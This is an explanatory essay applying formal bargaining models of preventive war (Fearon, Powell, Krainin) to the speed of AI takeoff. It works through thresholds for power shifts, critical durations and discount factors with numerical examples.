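# Preventive war and the speed of AI takeoff: what formal models of power shifts imply

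## Why a coming shift in power can make rational states fight

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be relatively weaker later. Political scientists have modeled such wars mathematically since the 1990s. In these models, one of two states is about to gain military power at the other's expense. The two can still fight even though both are rational, both know the facts, and some peaceful settlement would have served both better. Whether they do depends on how large the shift in power is, how fast it comes, how much the states care about the future, and how much they would lose in lives and resources by fighting.

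If one country's AI systems went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time, its military power might grow very quickly, and a rival that saw this coming might prefer to fight first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that states afraid of a rival's decisive advantage have resorted to preventive war before, and gives reasons both for and against expecting the same here. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, develop a framework of the variables that shape the risk. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that published assessments of the probability of preventive conflict range from low to high.

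The rising state is the one whose chance of winning a war is about to grow, and the declining state is its rival, whose chance will shrink. These terms describe only the direction of change, so the rising state may already be the stronger of the two, as in the case Patell and Guest consider, where the United States acquires powerful AI well before anyone else.

### The puzzle of war

States keep fighting wars even though wars are destructive. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) showed that it is not enough to explain a war by saying that a state expects to gain more than it loses. The other side would suffer losses too, so the two could instead divide the prize roughly as a war would be likely to divide it, and keep what the war would have destroyed.

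Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. A war would destroy 10 of it, and the winner would take the remaining 90. The rising state would win with probability 0.6, so it can expect 0.6 × 90 = 54 from fighting, and the declining state can expect 0.4 × 90 = 36. These are their war values, meaning what each state can expect to get by fighting now, which is also the least it will accept in peace. The war values add up to 90, and the other 10, which war would destroy, is the bargaining surplus. Any division that gives the rising state more than 54 and less than 64 leaves both states better off than war would. This interval is the bargaining range. A split of 60 to 40, for example, gives the rising state 6 more than it could expect from fighting and the declining state 4 more.

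Fearon sets up the costs slightly differently, subtracting a fixed amount from each side instead of a share of the prize. Two players bargain over $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at all of it. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31. This result needs three assumptions: that there is some true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently; that leaders do not prefer a gamble to a sure thing of the same average value; and that the states can divide the stake finely enough. States can even out a deal over something indivisible, such as a throne, by adding money or concessions on other issues, so the third assumption is less weak than it looks. The United States, for example, used money to acquire Louisiana and Alaska.

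If a bargaining range always exists, a rational explanation of war has to show why the two states don't settle within it. Fearon finds two explanations convincing. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and each has reason to bluff. The second is the commitment problem, in which a deal both sides prefer to war fails because one side will have reason to break it later and nobody can enforce it. Preventive war is a commitment problem, and it can happen without mistakes or malice. In Fearon's model, the two states agree on the current and future odds of winning and fully understand each other's motives.

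### How a future shift ruins the deal

To illustrate the commitment problem, suppose the stake in the example is worth 100 a year for ten years. A war would destroy a tenth of each year's value, and the winner would keep the rest for the whole period. The rising state's chance of winning is 0.6 now but will jump to 0.9 next year and stay there.

If the two states fight now, the declining state can expect 36 a year, or 360 in all, and the rising state can expect 540 in all. Both would prefer a permanent split that gives the rising state 60 a year and the declining state 40, for totals of 600 and 400. But by the second year the rising state would have a 90% chance of winning a war and could expect 81 a year from fighting, so it would have no reason to keep accepting 60. The declining state could then expect only 9 a year from fighting and would have to settle for about that much.

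Even the largest possible concession in the first year can't prevent war. If the rising state hands over the entire 100 that year and 9 in each of the next nine, the declining state ends up with 181, about half of the 360 it can expect from fighting at once. Even if the declining state captured the whole surplus in every later year, it would receive 19 a year and finish with only 271. So it attacks, and both states lose by it. The rising state would gladly promise to keep to 60, but the declining state can't rely on that promise because the rising state will decide later, from a much stronger position, whether to honour it.

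The declining state in this example fears the peace after the first year, when it will get 9 instead of the 40 it used to get. Nobody expects to be attacked after that year. Fearon stresses this point. An Iraq in control of Kuwait's oil, and perhaps Saudi Arabia's, could have charged more for oil, though it was never going to invade the United States in the early 1990s. In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia could have pressed harder in the Balkans at the expense of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, even without attacking either country. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nothing would have held it to its word once it was stronger. Fearon does not think this logic produced the First World War by itself, since Berlin seems to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down. Levy, in *Preventive War*, goes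 further and says he can think of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient on its own.

This affects what would reassure a rival. Patell and Guest concentrate on the most extreme fear, that a country with overwhelming AI would use it to threaten the survival of others. A state that convincingly ruled this out could still demand more on trade, territory and everything else, and on Fearon's account that prospect can be enough to motivate war. But a rival that felt sure of surviving might decide that the remaining loss was not worth a nuclear war.

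### Preventive and preemptive war

Levy distinguishes preemptive from preventive attacks, terms people often use interchangeably, by what the attacker is responding to. A state attacks preemptively when it believes an attack on it is imminent and wants the advantage of striking first. It attacks preventively in response to a longer-term shift in power, to stop the shift while that is still possible. The preemptor does not want a war and thinks it has no choice, while the preventer wants one in the short term to avoid the risk of fighting on worse terms later.

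Fearon illustrates preemption with two gunslingers and no sheriff. Each prefers peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The states in the example above can face the same incentive to strike first even if power doesn't change over time. Suppose the rising state wins with probability 0.7 if it strikes first and only 0.5 if its rival does. To refrain from striking, the rising state now needs at least 63 out of 100 and the declining state at least 45. Together they need 108, so no division can satisfy both. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces preventive and preemptive war to a common mechanism, large and rapid shifts in the distribution of power. They still differ in practice, since bombing a rival's data centres would be preventive if the aim were to keep it from pulling ahead, but preemptive if the rival seemed about to launch its missiles.

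### Five quantities

The models need five numbers. The last column gives their values in the ten-year example.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | win probability | the probability that the rising state would win a war fought at a given moment | 0.6, then 0.9 |
| Δ | size of the shift | the increase in p | 0.3 |
| T | duration of the shift | the number of years from the start of the rise in p to its end | 1 |
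| δ | discount factor | the value today of one unit received a year from now | 1 (no discounting) |
| d | cost of war | the fraction of everything at stake, now and later, that a war destroys | 0.1 |

A larger Δ means worse terms later for the declining state, and so a stronger reason to fight now. A larger d makes fighting less attractive and leaves more surplus to bargain over. A discount factor (δ) of 0.96 means that next year counts 4 percent less than this year and a loss ten years off counts about a third less, so states with a low δ will not fight over a distant decline. When T is long, the rising state has many years to compensate its rival for a series of small losses. Whether Δ refers to one period or to the whole shift therefore matters, because a steady rise from 0.6 to 0.9 over ten years is 0.3 in total but only 0.03 a year.

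Speed may also matter in ways that the simplest models omit. Levy suggests that leaders who do not know how far a rival will rise take the speed of its rise as a clue. A fast shift also leaves them less time to arm, find allies or seek an accommodation. Levy argues that even a shift that leaves the rival weaker can be enough to motivate preventive war, especially when it carries the rival across a threshold such as the possession of nuclear weapons.

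### Takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

AI takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts many years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy is mainly about an earlier period, which starts with AI that is below human level but already has a huge impact and ends at human level. The meaning of "slow" also varies. In the Planned Obsolescence post *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra uses it for a takeoff that still transforms the world beyond recognition within a matter of years. Comparing two forecasts therefore requires checking their start and end points before relying on the labels.

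A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. In the models this means p close to 1. Patell and Guest use a stricter definition, under which the holder must also be able to keep its position indefinitely, and they think it far from clear that AI could confer such an advantage. The holder would have to limit the harm from a retaliatory strike to a level it could bear, which would be very hard against a rival with nuclear weapons. Fearon, who set out the commitment problem, also doubts that AI will produce so extreme a shift. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even very advanced AI would provide neither a reliable disarming first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defence.

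The danger remains even so, because states act on their own estimate of p. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that fear of a disarming strike could provoke preventive action even if the strike were technically infeasible. States could also make the opposite error. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that policymakers with no experience of such a technology are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely. But it argues that if a rival's AI were visibly improving at explosive speed, leaders might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

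When takeoff starts and how long it lasts are separate questions, though discussions of AI often confuse them. A takeoff could begin next year and take a decade, or begin in 2045 and take three months. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI catastrophe now expect human-level AI soon and a very slow takeoff after it. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts the two separately, and one of its forecasters adjusted the results towards both a later start and a faster takeoff. It is also unclear whether an earlier start goes with a slower or a faster takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that an early start makes a slow takeoff more likely, partly because coordination is easier now than it will be later, whereas Cotra expects slower takeoffs to go with later starts.

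The incentive to fight depends on how long the shift takes, which directly affects T, rather than on when it starts. In the models, the declining state loses nothing by waiting as long as p has not begun to change, because it can fight next year at the same odds as today. The start date still matters because it determines how much time governments have to prepare, negotiate or build defences.

### The steps of an assessment

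We can judge whether a particular takeoff would give a rival reason to attack through the following steps. The first two are mathematical, so their results hold whenever their assumptions do. The third and fourth require estimates about AI and war that nobody can yet make with much confidence.

1. Compute how large a shift must be to cause war if it happens in a single step.
2. Spread the shift over several years and find the critical duration, the longest a steady shift of a given size can take and still make war unavoidable in the model.
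3. Turn the takeoff into a size and a duration.
4. Estimate what an attack would cost and how much of the shift it would really prevent.
5. Judge whether the rival could see the shift coming, and whether its threat to attack could deter the rising state from attempting it.
6. Judge whether a deal could remove the incentive.
7. Check the models against history and experiments.
8. Compare fast and slow takeoffs in numbers, and decide how much weight the answer can bear.

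## Computing the threshold for a shift that happens in one step

The simplest shift to analyse is a single jump, where the rising state's chance of winning goes up once, between this year and the next, and then stays where it is. Fearon solved this case in 1995 for one way of bargaining. The political scientist Robert Powell later found a condition that holds for any way of bargaining, which gives a formula for how large the jump has to be to cause war.

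### Fearon's model

Two states divide something worth 1 a year, forever. Each year the rising state announces the share it wants, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole stake from then on, but war does one-time damage to each side. With a yearly discount factor of δ, a stream of 1 a year is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ) today, which is 25 if δ is 0.96.

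The rising state's chance of winning a war is p₁ this year and p₂ from next year on, and c is the declining state's cost of fighting, measured in years' worth of the stake. Fearon works backwards from next year. Power no longer changes from then on, so the rising state demands as much as it can without provoking a war. Fighting then would be worth the equivalent of 1 − p₂ − c(1 − δ) a year to the declining state, so the rising state leaves it exactly that and takes the rest.

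This year, the most generous thing the rising state can do is demand nothing. The declining state then gets 1 now and 1 − p₂ − c(1 − δ) in every later year. It attacks if even this is worth less than fighting at once:

(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ[1 − p₂ − c(1 − δ)]/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting terms leaves

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose the two states start out evenly matched, δ is 0.96, and the declining state would lose five years' worth of the stake by fighting. The right-hand side is then only 0.008, and the declining state attacks if p₂ is above 0.53, three percentage points above an even chance.

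The threshold is this low mainly because the rising state sets the terms. Once power has shifted, the rising state keeps everything the two states save by not fighting, so the declining state gains from peace only in the first year. Fearon points out that the declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position would not weaken, and it would have no need to attack now.

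### Powell's condition

In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) drops the assumption that the rising state sets the terms. He looks instead for the largest peace offer the declining state could believe. *War as a Commitment Problem* applies the result to preventive war.

Write V for the value of the whole stream, 1/(1 − δ). Write R₁ and R₂ for the rising state's war value this year and next year, and D₁ for the declining state's war value this year. The rising state can hand over the entire stake this year, which is worth 1. From next year on there will again be V to divide, but by then the rising state could secure R₂ by fighting, and nobody would believe a promise to accept less than that. So it can credibly promise no more than V − R₂ from next year on, which is worth δ(V − R₂) today. The most it can credibly offer is therefore everything today plus whatever it will not be able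 to take by force tomorrow:

1 + δ(V − R₂)

In the ten-year example, this was the 271 that the declining state could get at the very most. War follows if fighting now is worth more than the best credible offer:

D₁ > 1 + δ(V − R₂)

The whole stream consists of this year's stake and everything after it, so V = 1 + δV. That turns the right-hand side into V − δR₂, and the condition becomes

D₁ + δR₂ > V

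The declining state can secure D₁ by fighting now, and the rising state can secure R₂ by fighting next year. If the two claims together exceed everything there is to divide, no peaceful arrangement can meet both. Subtracting R₁ and D₁ from each side gives the form that *War as a Commitment Problem* uses:

δR₂ − R₁ > V − (R₁ + D₁)

The left-hand side is the one-period rise in the rising state's war value, with next year's value discounted to today, and the right-hand side is the bargaining surplus. War follows when the rise is larger than the surplus. If power does not change, R₂ equals R₁ and the left-hand side is negative, so the condition cannot hold.

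### The threshold for Δ

To get a formula for the size of the shift, suppose that war destroys a fraction d of the whole stream. The rising state's war value is p(1 − d)/(1 − δ) this year and (p + Δ)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) next year. The two states' war values this year add up to (1 − d)/(1 − δ), which leaves a surplus of d/(1 − δ). Putting these into the condition and multiplying through by 1 − δ gives

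δ(p + Δ)(1 − d) − p(1 − d) > d

Dividing by 1 − d and solving for Δ gives the threshold:

Δ > (1 − δ)p/δ + d/(δ(1 − d))

As δ approaches 1, the first term approaches 0 and the second approaches d/(1 − d). So for very patient states, the jump has to exceed the ratio of what a war would destroy to what would survive it.

If p = 0.5, δ = 0.96, d = 0.2 and the stake is worth 100 a year, the whole stream is worth 2,500. A war would destroy 500 of it, and each state can expect 1,000 from fighting now. The formula gives a threshold of 0.021 + 0.260, or about 0.28.

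If the rising state's chance of winning jumps from 0.5 to 0.7, it could get 1,400 by fighting next year. That leaves 1,100 for the declining state, worth 1,056 today. Adding this year's 100 brings the best credible offer to 1,156, more than the 1,000 the declining state would get by fighting now. If the chance jumps to 0.9 instead, the rising state could get 1,800 next year, and the best credible offer falls to 772, so the declining state attacks.

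The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Smallest jump that makes war unavoidable |
|---|---|
| None (p = 0.5, δ = 0.96, d = 0.2) | 0.28 |
| p = 0.1 | 0.26 |
| p = 0.7 | 0.29 |
| δ = 0.90 | 0.33 |
| δ = 0.99 | 0.26 |
| d = 0.05 | 0.08 |
| d = 0.1 | 0.14 |
| d = 0.3 | 0.47 |
| d = 0.4 | None (0.72 would take p above 1) |

The threshold depends mainly on d, how much a war would destroy. Doubling d from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the threshold, while large changes in p and δ barely move it. An error in estimating d will therefore distort the result more than an error in estimating δ, how much governments care about the future.

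Because p cannot rise above 1, a large enough jump is impossible from some starting points. With δ at 0.96 and d at 0.2, no jump makes war unavoidable if the rising state already has a better than 71% chance of winning, because its rival has too little to gain from fighting now, however bad the future looks. If war would destroy half or more of everything at stake, d/(1 − d) is at least 1, and no jump from any starting point makes war unavoidable.

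The period in the formula need not be a year. If the jump takes a month, the discount factor for that period is about 0.997, and the threshold in the example falls only from 0.28 to 0.25. In this model, speeding up a shift that already takes a year or less hardly changes the incentive for preventive war.

### Costs paid once and costs that last

Fearon has each state pay for a war once, whereas the formula above treats the cost as a share of the whole stream. The choice looks technical, but it can change the answer completely. With one-off costs of c for the declining state and k for the rising state, Powell's condition becomes

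Δ > (1 − δ)(p + c + δk)/δ

The whole right-hand side is multiplied by 1 − δ, so the threshold falls towards zero as the states become more patient. The table compares the two kinds of cost for evenly matched states. In the one-off case, each state loses two and a half years' worth of the stake, so at δ = 0.96 the combined cost is 20 percent of the stream.

| δ | Combined one-off cost as a share of the stream | Threshold, one-off cost | Threshold, d = 0.2 |
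|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 20% | 0.225 | 0.281 |
| 0.99 | 5% | 0.055 | 0.258 |
| 0.999 | 0.5% | 0.006 | 0.251 |

A more patient state puts a higher value on the stream, but a one-off war cost of five years' worth of the stake stays the same. For a patient enough state, that cost is negligible relative to the stream, and even a tiny permanent advantage is worth a war. *War as a Commitment Problem* cites this as a reason to distrust results that depend on one-off costs, and suggests that a proportional cost is perhaps the more natural assumption. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, avoids the problem by assuming that war destroys all of the current period's stake and a fraction of everything later.

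How to model the losses from a war depends on how long they last. Dead citizens and ruined cities reduce what a country has for decades, so they are modeled well as a fraction of the stream. The munitions spent on a short air campaign are closer to a one-off cost. Multiplying a one-off cost by 1 − δ roughly converts it into a fraction that we can use in the main formula. At δ = 0.96, a one-off cost equal to one year's worth of the stake gives a d of 0.04.

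### What the threshold guarantees

Powell calls his condition sufficient. If it holds, war follows, but if it fails, war may still happen for other reasons.

The guarantee holds for any bargaining procedure, regardless of who proposes, how many offers the states exchange in a year, or whether they can reject an offer and wait. The derivation uses only the facts that each state can choose to fight in any period, so neither will settle for less than its war value, and that the two cannot divide more than there is. Powell proves the result for stochastic games, in which the situation can change from one period to the next through chance or the players' actions. If every peaceful course of events includes a point where the condition holds, then in each of them at least one state has a reason to fight, and no equilibrium is peaceful.

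Powell finds the same logic outside international relations, in the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model of coups. In it, a rich elite has lost power, and a coup to regain it is worthwhile only during an economic crisis. The poor majority would like to buy the elite off by promising years of low taxes. But the crisis and the threat of a coup will probably be over by next year, so the elite does not believe the promise and seizes power during the crisis.

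Below the threshold, the outcome depends on how the states would share what they save by not fighting. The threshold assumes the best credible offer, which gives all of those savings to the declining state and so is the most favourable to peace. In the example with p = 0.5, δ = 0.96 and d = 0.2, the threshold is 0.28. If the two states would split the savings evenly after the shift, the declining state has reason to attack over a jump of 0.16. If the rising state would keep them all, as in Fearon's model, a jump of 0.03 is enough, even with a proportional cost. *War as a Commitment Problem* describes a state's share of the savings as a cushion against adverse shifts.

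No way of bargaining could keep the peace once the jump reaches 0.28, but war can become a danger at much smaller jumps. Even if a war would destroy half of everything, so that no jump makes it unavoidable, a declining state that expected its rival to keep all the savings from avoiding war would still fight over a jump of about 0.06.

War is also possible when the condition is not met, because a shift may last many periods. Krainin (2015) shows that such shifts can lead to war under broader conditions than the one-period result covers.

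The condition requires a very large shift in power, and Powell concedes that this "may seem substantively suspect" as an account of real wars. A state whose economy suffers a shock can offset part of the effect on its military power by moving spending from consumption to arms. The condition does not explain how power could shift so far so quickly, so Powell wants a separate explanation.

### First strikes and concessions as power shifts

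One answer is that power can jump without any growth in either side's forces, as it does when striking first brings an advantage. Let the rising state win with probability p + f if it attacks and p − f if its rival does. To refrain from attacking, the two states then need at least (p + f)(1 − d) and (1 − p + f)(1 − d) of the stake, which together exceed 1 when

2f > d/(1 − d)

This is the same threshold as for patient states, with 2f in place of Δ. In the earlier first-strike example, 2f was 0.2, well above the threshold of 0.11 when d is 0.1. *War as a Commitment Problem* explains why the thresholds match by treating restraint as a shift in power. A state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which lowers its own prospects by 2f.

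The two kinds of shift also add up. If the declining state doesn't attack, it loses Δ because its rival grows and 2f because its rival may now strike first. With d at 0.2, very patient states could stay at peace despite a jump of 0.15 or a first-strike advantage of 0.12, but not both, since the total of 0.27 is above 0.25.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in 1914 apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same military technology until that July. He thinks it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of workable deals and so make other causes of war more dangerous. He also notes that this commitment problem arises only if attacking improves a state's odds of winning. If attacking only means smaller losses than defending, the range narrows but some deals remain workable.

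Concessions can also shift power when the thing conceded is a source of strength. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finnish government refused, and the Winter War followed. Fearon says one of the main reasons for the refusal was that the government feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found an important case in which a state can reasonably give up something of military value. In the model, two states bargain over territory, and each state's chance of winning a war next period depends on how much land it holds now. If that chance changes smoothly with territory, the states never fight. Each period, the state making demands asks for just enough land to leave its rival indifferent between conceding and going to war, and the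 border moves in small steps.

War becomes possible when strength jumps at some point on the map, such as a mountain pass or a river crossing, or when the states can only trade land in large pieces. With Fearon's one-off costs, a jump of any size can cause war between sufficiently patient states. *War as a Commitment Problem* reworks the model with a proportional cost and finds that war requires a jump of at least d/(1 − d) if the state giving up land makes the offers. If the state gaining land makes them, any jump can still cause war.

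Even a very large total shift in power can happen without war if there are no jumps. In Fearon's model, when a little extra land greatly improves a state's odds in a war, the weaker state can lose all or nearly all of its territory through a series of small concessions without ever preferring to fight.

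## Allowing for shifts that take years

The one-period condition compares the rising state's prospects now with its prospects one period later, but the model doesn't specify how long a period is. For a shift that takes years, the length chosen can determine whether the condition predicts war. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning climbs steadily from 1/3 to 0.97 over twelve years, with δ at 0.96 and d at 0.2. If a period is a year, the smallest jump that makes war unavoidable is 0.27, and this shift adds only about 0.05 a year. If a period is the whole twelve years, the discount factor for one period is 0.96¹², or 0.61, and the threshold is 0.62. The total rise of 0.64 exceeds that threshold, so the condition now predicts certain war.

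The yearly version leaves out how the losses add up. The twelve-year version adds them up, but it assumes the states can neither fight nor strike a new deal until the twelve years are over. To compare a fast takeoff with a slow one, we need a condition that accounts for the whole path of p and still lets the states act every year.

### Krainin's condition

*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2015) provides one for shifts that last any number of periods. It relies on the rising state being able to wait and fight in the year that suits it best, rather than having to choose between now and next year.

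Write Rₖ for the rising state's war value k years from now, which is worth δᵏRₖ today. In a peace that lasts, the rising state can't end up with less than this. The worst it can do in the first k years is receive nothing, and from then on it can insist on at least what it could take by force. The same is true for every k, so the year that counts is the one in which δᵏRₖ is highest. The declining state, for its part, can't end up with less than D₀, its war value today. The two together can't have more than V, the value of the whole stream. So war must occur at some point if

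D₀ > V − (the highest value of δᵏRₖ)

With k = 1, this is the one-period condition. To state it in terms of p, put in D₀ = (1 − p₀)(1 − d)V and Rₖ = pₖ(1 − d)V, and divide through by (1 − d)V. War is unavoidable if, for some year k,

δᵏpₖ > p₀ + d/(1 − d)

The left-hand side is the rising state's future chance of winning, discounted for the years the shift takes. The right-hand side depends only on today's odds and the cost of war.

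If p starts at 1/3, δ is 0.96 and d is 0.2, as in the twelve-year case above, the right-hand side is 0.583. The table shows how far p has to rise for shifts of different lengths, and the yearly growth this requires. The growth rates are relative to p, so 82 percent growth takes p from 0.33 to 0.61.

| Length of the shift | War is unavoidable if p ends above | Yearly growth in p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.61 | 82% |
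| 2 years | 0.63 | 38% |
| 5 years | 0.72 | 17% |
| 10 years | 0.88 | 10% |
| 12 years | 0.95 | 9% |

Growth of 9 percent a year adds only three percentage points to p in the first year, far below the one-period threshold, but twelve years of such growth make war unavoidable. Krainin concludes from the general condition that slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, and sees this as a link between bargaining models and power transition theory, an older school that explains major wars by long-run changes in national strength. The general condition also partly addresses Powell's worry that the one-period condition requires implausibly large and sudden shifts.

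Slow shifts are less dangerous than fast ones. The yearly rate in the last column falls as the shift gets longer, but the total rise needed to force war gets larger. A rise from 1/3 to 0.62 forces war if it takes one year, because 0.96 × 0.62 is 0.595, just above 0.583. If the same rise takes ten years, the left-hand side is 0.41 and peace is possible. If the shift takes more than thirteen years, even a rise to certain victory is not enough to force war.

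A slower shift makes preventive war easier to avoid because the rising state has to compensate its rival mostly out of the current stake, a constraint Powell likens to a borrower's shortage of cash. In a ten-year shift, the rising state has ten years' stakes to hand over before it becomes strong, compared with one year's stake in a one-year shift.

### The critical duration

For a steady rise from p₀ to p_T over T years, the condition becomes δᵀp_T > p₀ + d/(1 − d). Taking logarithms and dividing by ln δ, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the critical duration:

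T < ln[(p₀ + d/(1 − d))/p_T] / ln δ

Suppose two states are evenly matched, but one is rising to a 95 percent chance of winning a war. With δ at 0.96 and d at 0.2, the formula gives ln(0.75/0.95)/ln 0.96, or 5.8 years. If the rise takes less time than that, war is unavoidable in the model.

For example, if the stake is worth 100 a year, the whole stream is worth 2,500, and the declining state can expect 1,000 from fighting now. Once the rising state's chance of winning reaches 0.95, it could expect 1,900 from a war, so a deal can leave the declining state at most 600. If the rise takes six years, the rising state can hand over the full 100 in each of them, which is worth 543 today. The later 600 is worth 470 today, which brings the total to 1,013, so the declining state can accept. If the rise takes five years, the best possible deal is worth only 951, and the declining state attacks.

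The formula assumes that the rising state's threat is worth most at the end of the shift. That holds in this case, but not always when the rising state starts out very weak and war causes small losses. For a straight-line rise from 0.1 to 0.95 with d at 0.05, the formula gives 45 years as the longest shift that would force war, but checking every year of the shift gives about 70.

As δ approaches 1, δᵀ approaches 1 for any given T, and the condition reduces to p_T − p₀ > d/(1 − d). Very patient states therefore care only about the total size of the shift. At δ = 0.999, the critical duration in the example is 236 years, so spreading a takeoff over a decade would not prevent the war.

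The other limit is that no speed is enough if p₀ + d/(1 − d) is at least 1, because p can't rise above 1 and waiting only lowers the left-hand side. For evenly matched states, this happens if a war would destroy at least a third of everything at stake. If a war would destroy a fifth, it happens if the rising state already has at least a 75 percent chance of winning.

Close to that boundary, the critical duration is very sensitive to d, the share of what is at stake that a war would destroy. In the example, the critical duration is almost eleven years if d is 0.1 and about seven months if d is 0.3. Judging whether a takeoff of a few years is slow enough therefore requires knowing whether a war would destroy closer to 10% or 30% of what is at stake.

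A longer shift can also create a reason for war. In *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts* (Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel 2025), the rising state pays to arm each time it gains power. It could fight now and spend that money on something else, so it accepts peace only if the declining state compensates it for the expense. When enough years of arming lie ahead, the total compensation exceeds what a war would destroy, and the declining state prefers to fight.

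The cost of arming is unlikely to matter for a short takeoff. With a stake of 100 a year and the same δ and d as before, a war destroys 500. Arming would have to cost more than the entire stake every year for its discounted total to reach 500 within five years. At 30 a year, this would take nearly thirty years, and at 20 a year the total would never reach 500.

### When the war comes

When Krainin's condition holds, peace can't last through the whole shift. Krainin's other main result is that the war may start after some delay rather than at the beginning of the shift.

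Suppose the states start evenly matched, p rises by 0.01 a year for ten years, and then it jumps from 0.60 to 0.95 in the eleventh. The declining state can expect 1,000 from fighting today. If it waits a year, its war value falls to 980, worth 941 today, and the rising state can cover the difference from the first year's 100. Both gain by delaying the war, since each year of peace saves the 20 that war would have destroyed. After ten years the declining state's war value is 800. Waiting another year would bring it at most 676, so it attacks, with a 40 percent chance of winning instead of the 50 percent it had at the start.

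The declining state didn't attack earlier, when its chances were better, because the rising state could compensate it for each year's loss while the decline was slow, but not for the loss from the sudden jump.

For the same reason, a distant jump only postpones the decision. If p stays at 0.5 for a decade and then jumps to 0.95, Krainin's condition fails at first because the jump is heavily discounted. The condition begins to hold when the jump is five years away, but even then the declining state loses nothing by waiting until the last year before it. An analyst who finds no incentive to fight today over a takeoff expected in fifteen years has therefore learned little about whether there will be one in the fourteenth year. The calculation also assumes that the declining state knows when that last year is. A state that might miss it has a reason to act sooner.

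### Who makes the offers

The critical duration and the one-step threshold both assume that the declining state gets the best deal its rival could credibly offer. A rising state that could dictate terms would concede far less.

Powell works out what happens when the state gaining power makes all the offers. War breaks out as soon as waiting one period would cost the declining state more, in discounted war value, than the whole stake for that period. With a proportional cost of war, that means war begins in the first year in which p is about to rise by more than

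(1 − δ)[p + d/(1 − d)]/δ

For evenly matched states with δ at 0.96 and d at 0.2, this gives the same 0.03 as for a single jump. For a shift that takes years, that is a speed limit of about three percentage points a year. This yearly limit hardly depends on the length of a period, because if the states bargained every month instead, the limit per period would be about a twelfth as large.

A steady rise from 0.5 to 0.95 exceeds this limit if it takes fourteen years or less. When the declining state gets the best possible deal, war is unavoidable only if the rise takes 5.8 years or less. The two versions of the model therefore give different results for a takeoff that shifts power over ten years. The outcome depends on how the states would share the gains from peace, which no one can infer from a forecast of AI progress.

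Powell also lets the yearly stake vary, for example with the economy. In a bad year the rising state has less to hand over, so a shift that could have passed peacefully in ordinary times can lead to war.

### Choosing a discount factor

δ barely affects the threshold when the whole shift happens in one step, but it becomes one of the most important inputs when the shift takes years. The critical duration is inversely proportional to −ln δ, which is roughly a state's annual discount rate, so halving that rate doubles the critical duration. The next table uses the same example, a rise from 0.5 to 0.95 with d at 0.2.

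| δ | Critical duration |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 24 years |
| 0.96 | 5.8 years |
| 0.90 | 2.2 years |
| 0.72 | 9 months |

One way to choose δ is to use interest rates. A state that discounts the future at 1 to 4 percent a year, after inflation, has a δ between 0.99 and 0.96. This treats the state as a single investor with an unlimited time horizon, which suits a government that focuses on the nation's long-run position.

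The people who decide on war may discount the future more heavily. Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020) point out in *Stall Wars* that a discount factor can stand for plain impatience or for doubt about how long the interaction will continue. Suppose a leader has a one-in-four chance of losing office each year and doesn't care what happens afterwards. Combined with ordinary discounting of 4 percent, that gives an annual discount factor of 0.75 × 0.96 = 0.72. A two-year takeoff would then be slow enough for peace, although it would force war between states with a δ of 0.96. But 0.72 is probably too low for most governments, since armies, ministries and ruling parties outlast individual leaders, and leaders often care about what they leave behind.

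In the best-known models of cooperation, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players who expect to keep meeting have more reason to treat each other well, because each can punish the other later. Tingley stresses in *The Dark Side of the Future* that a coming shift in power reverses this, so that patience makes war more likely. The more likely the declining state is to face a stronger opponent again, the more it gains by fighting while the odds are still good. Tingley also quotes the political scientists Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy, who argue that democratic leaders in particular tend to have short time horizons, which weakens their reasons to act now against a future threat. They add that these horizons are extremely difficult to measure. An assessment should therefore try several values of δ and treat a result that holds at only one of them as weak.

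Raising δ can also lower d, because a one-off cost counts for less when states are more patient. If all the costs in the example were one-off, d would fall from 0.2 to 0.05 at a δ of 0.99, and the critical duration in the table's first row would rise from 24 years to 54. If most of the cost of war is one-off, patience therefore makes war more likely both directly and by lowering d.

A government may also discount the future because it fears that it won't survive. A danger that exists whatever the government does, such as a revolution at home, lowers δ and makes fighting over the future less attractive. A 10 percent annual risk of this kind would reduce δ from 0.96 to 0.86 and the critical duration from 5.8 years to 1.6.

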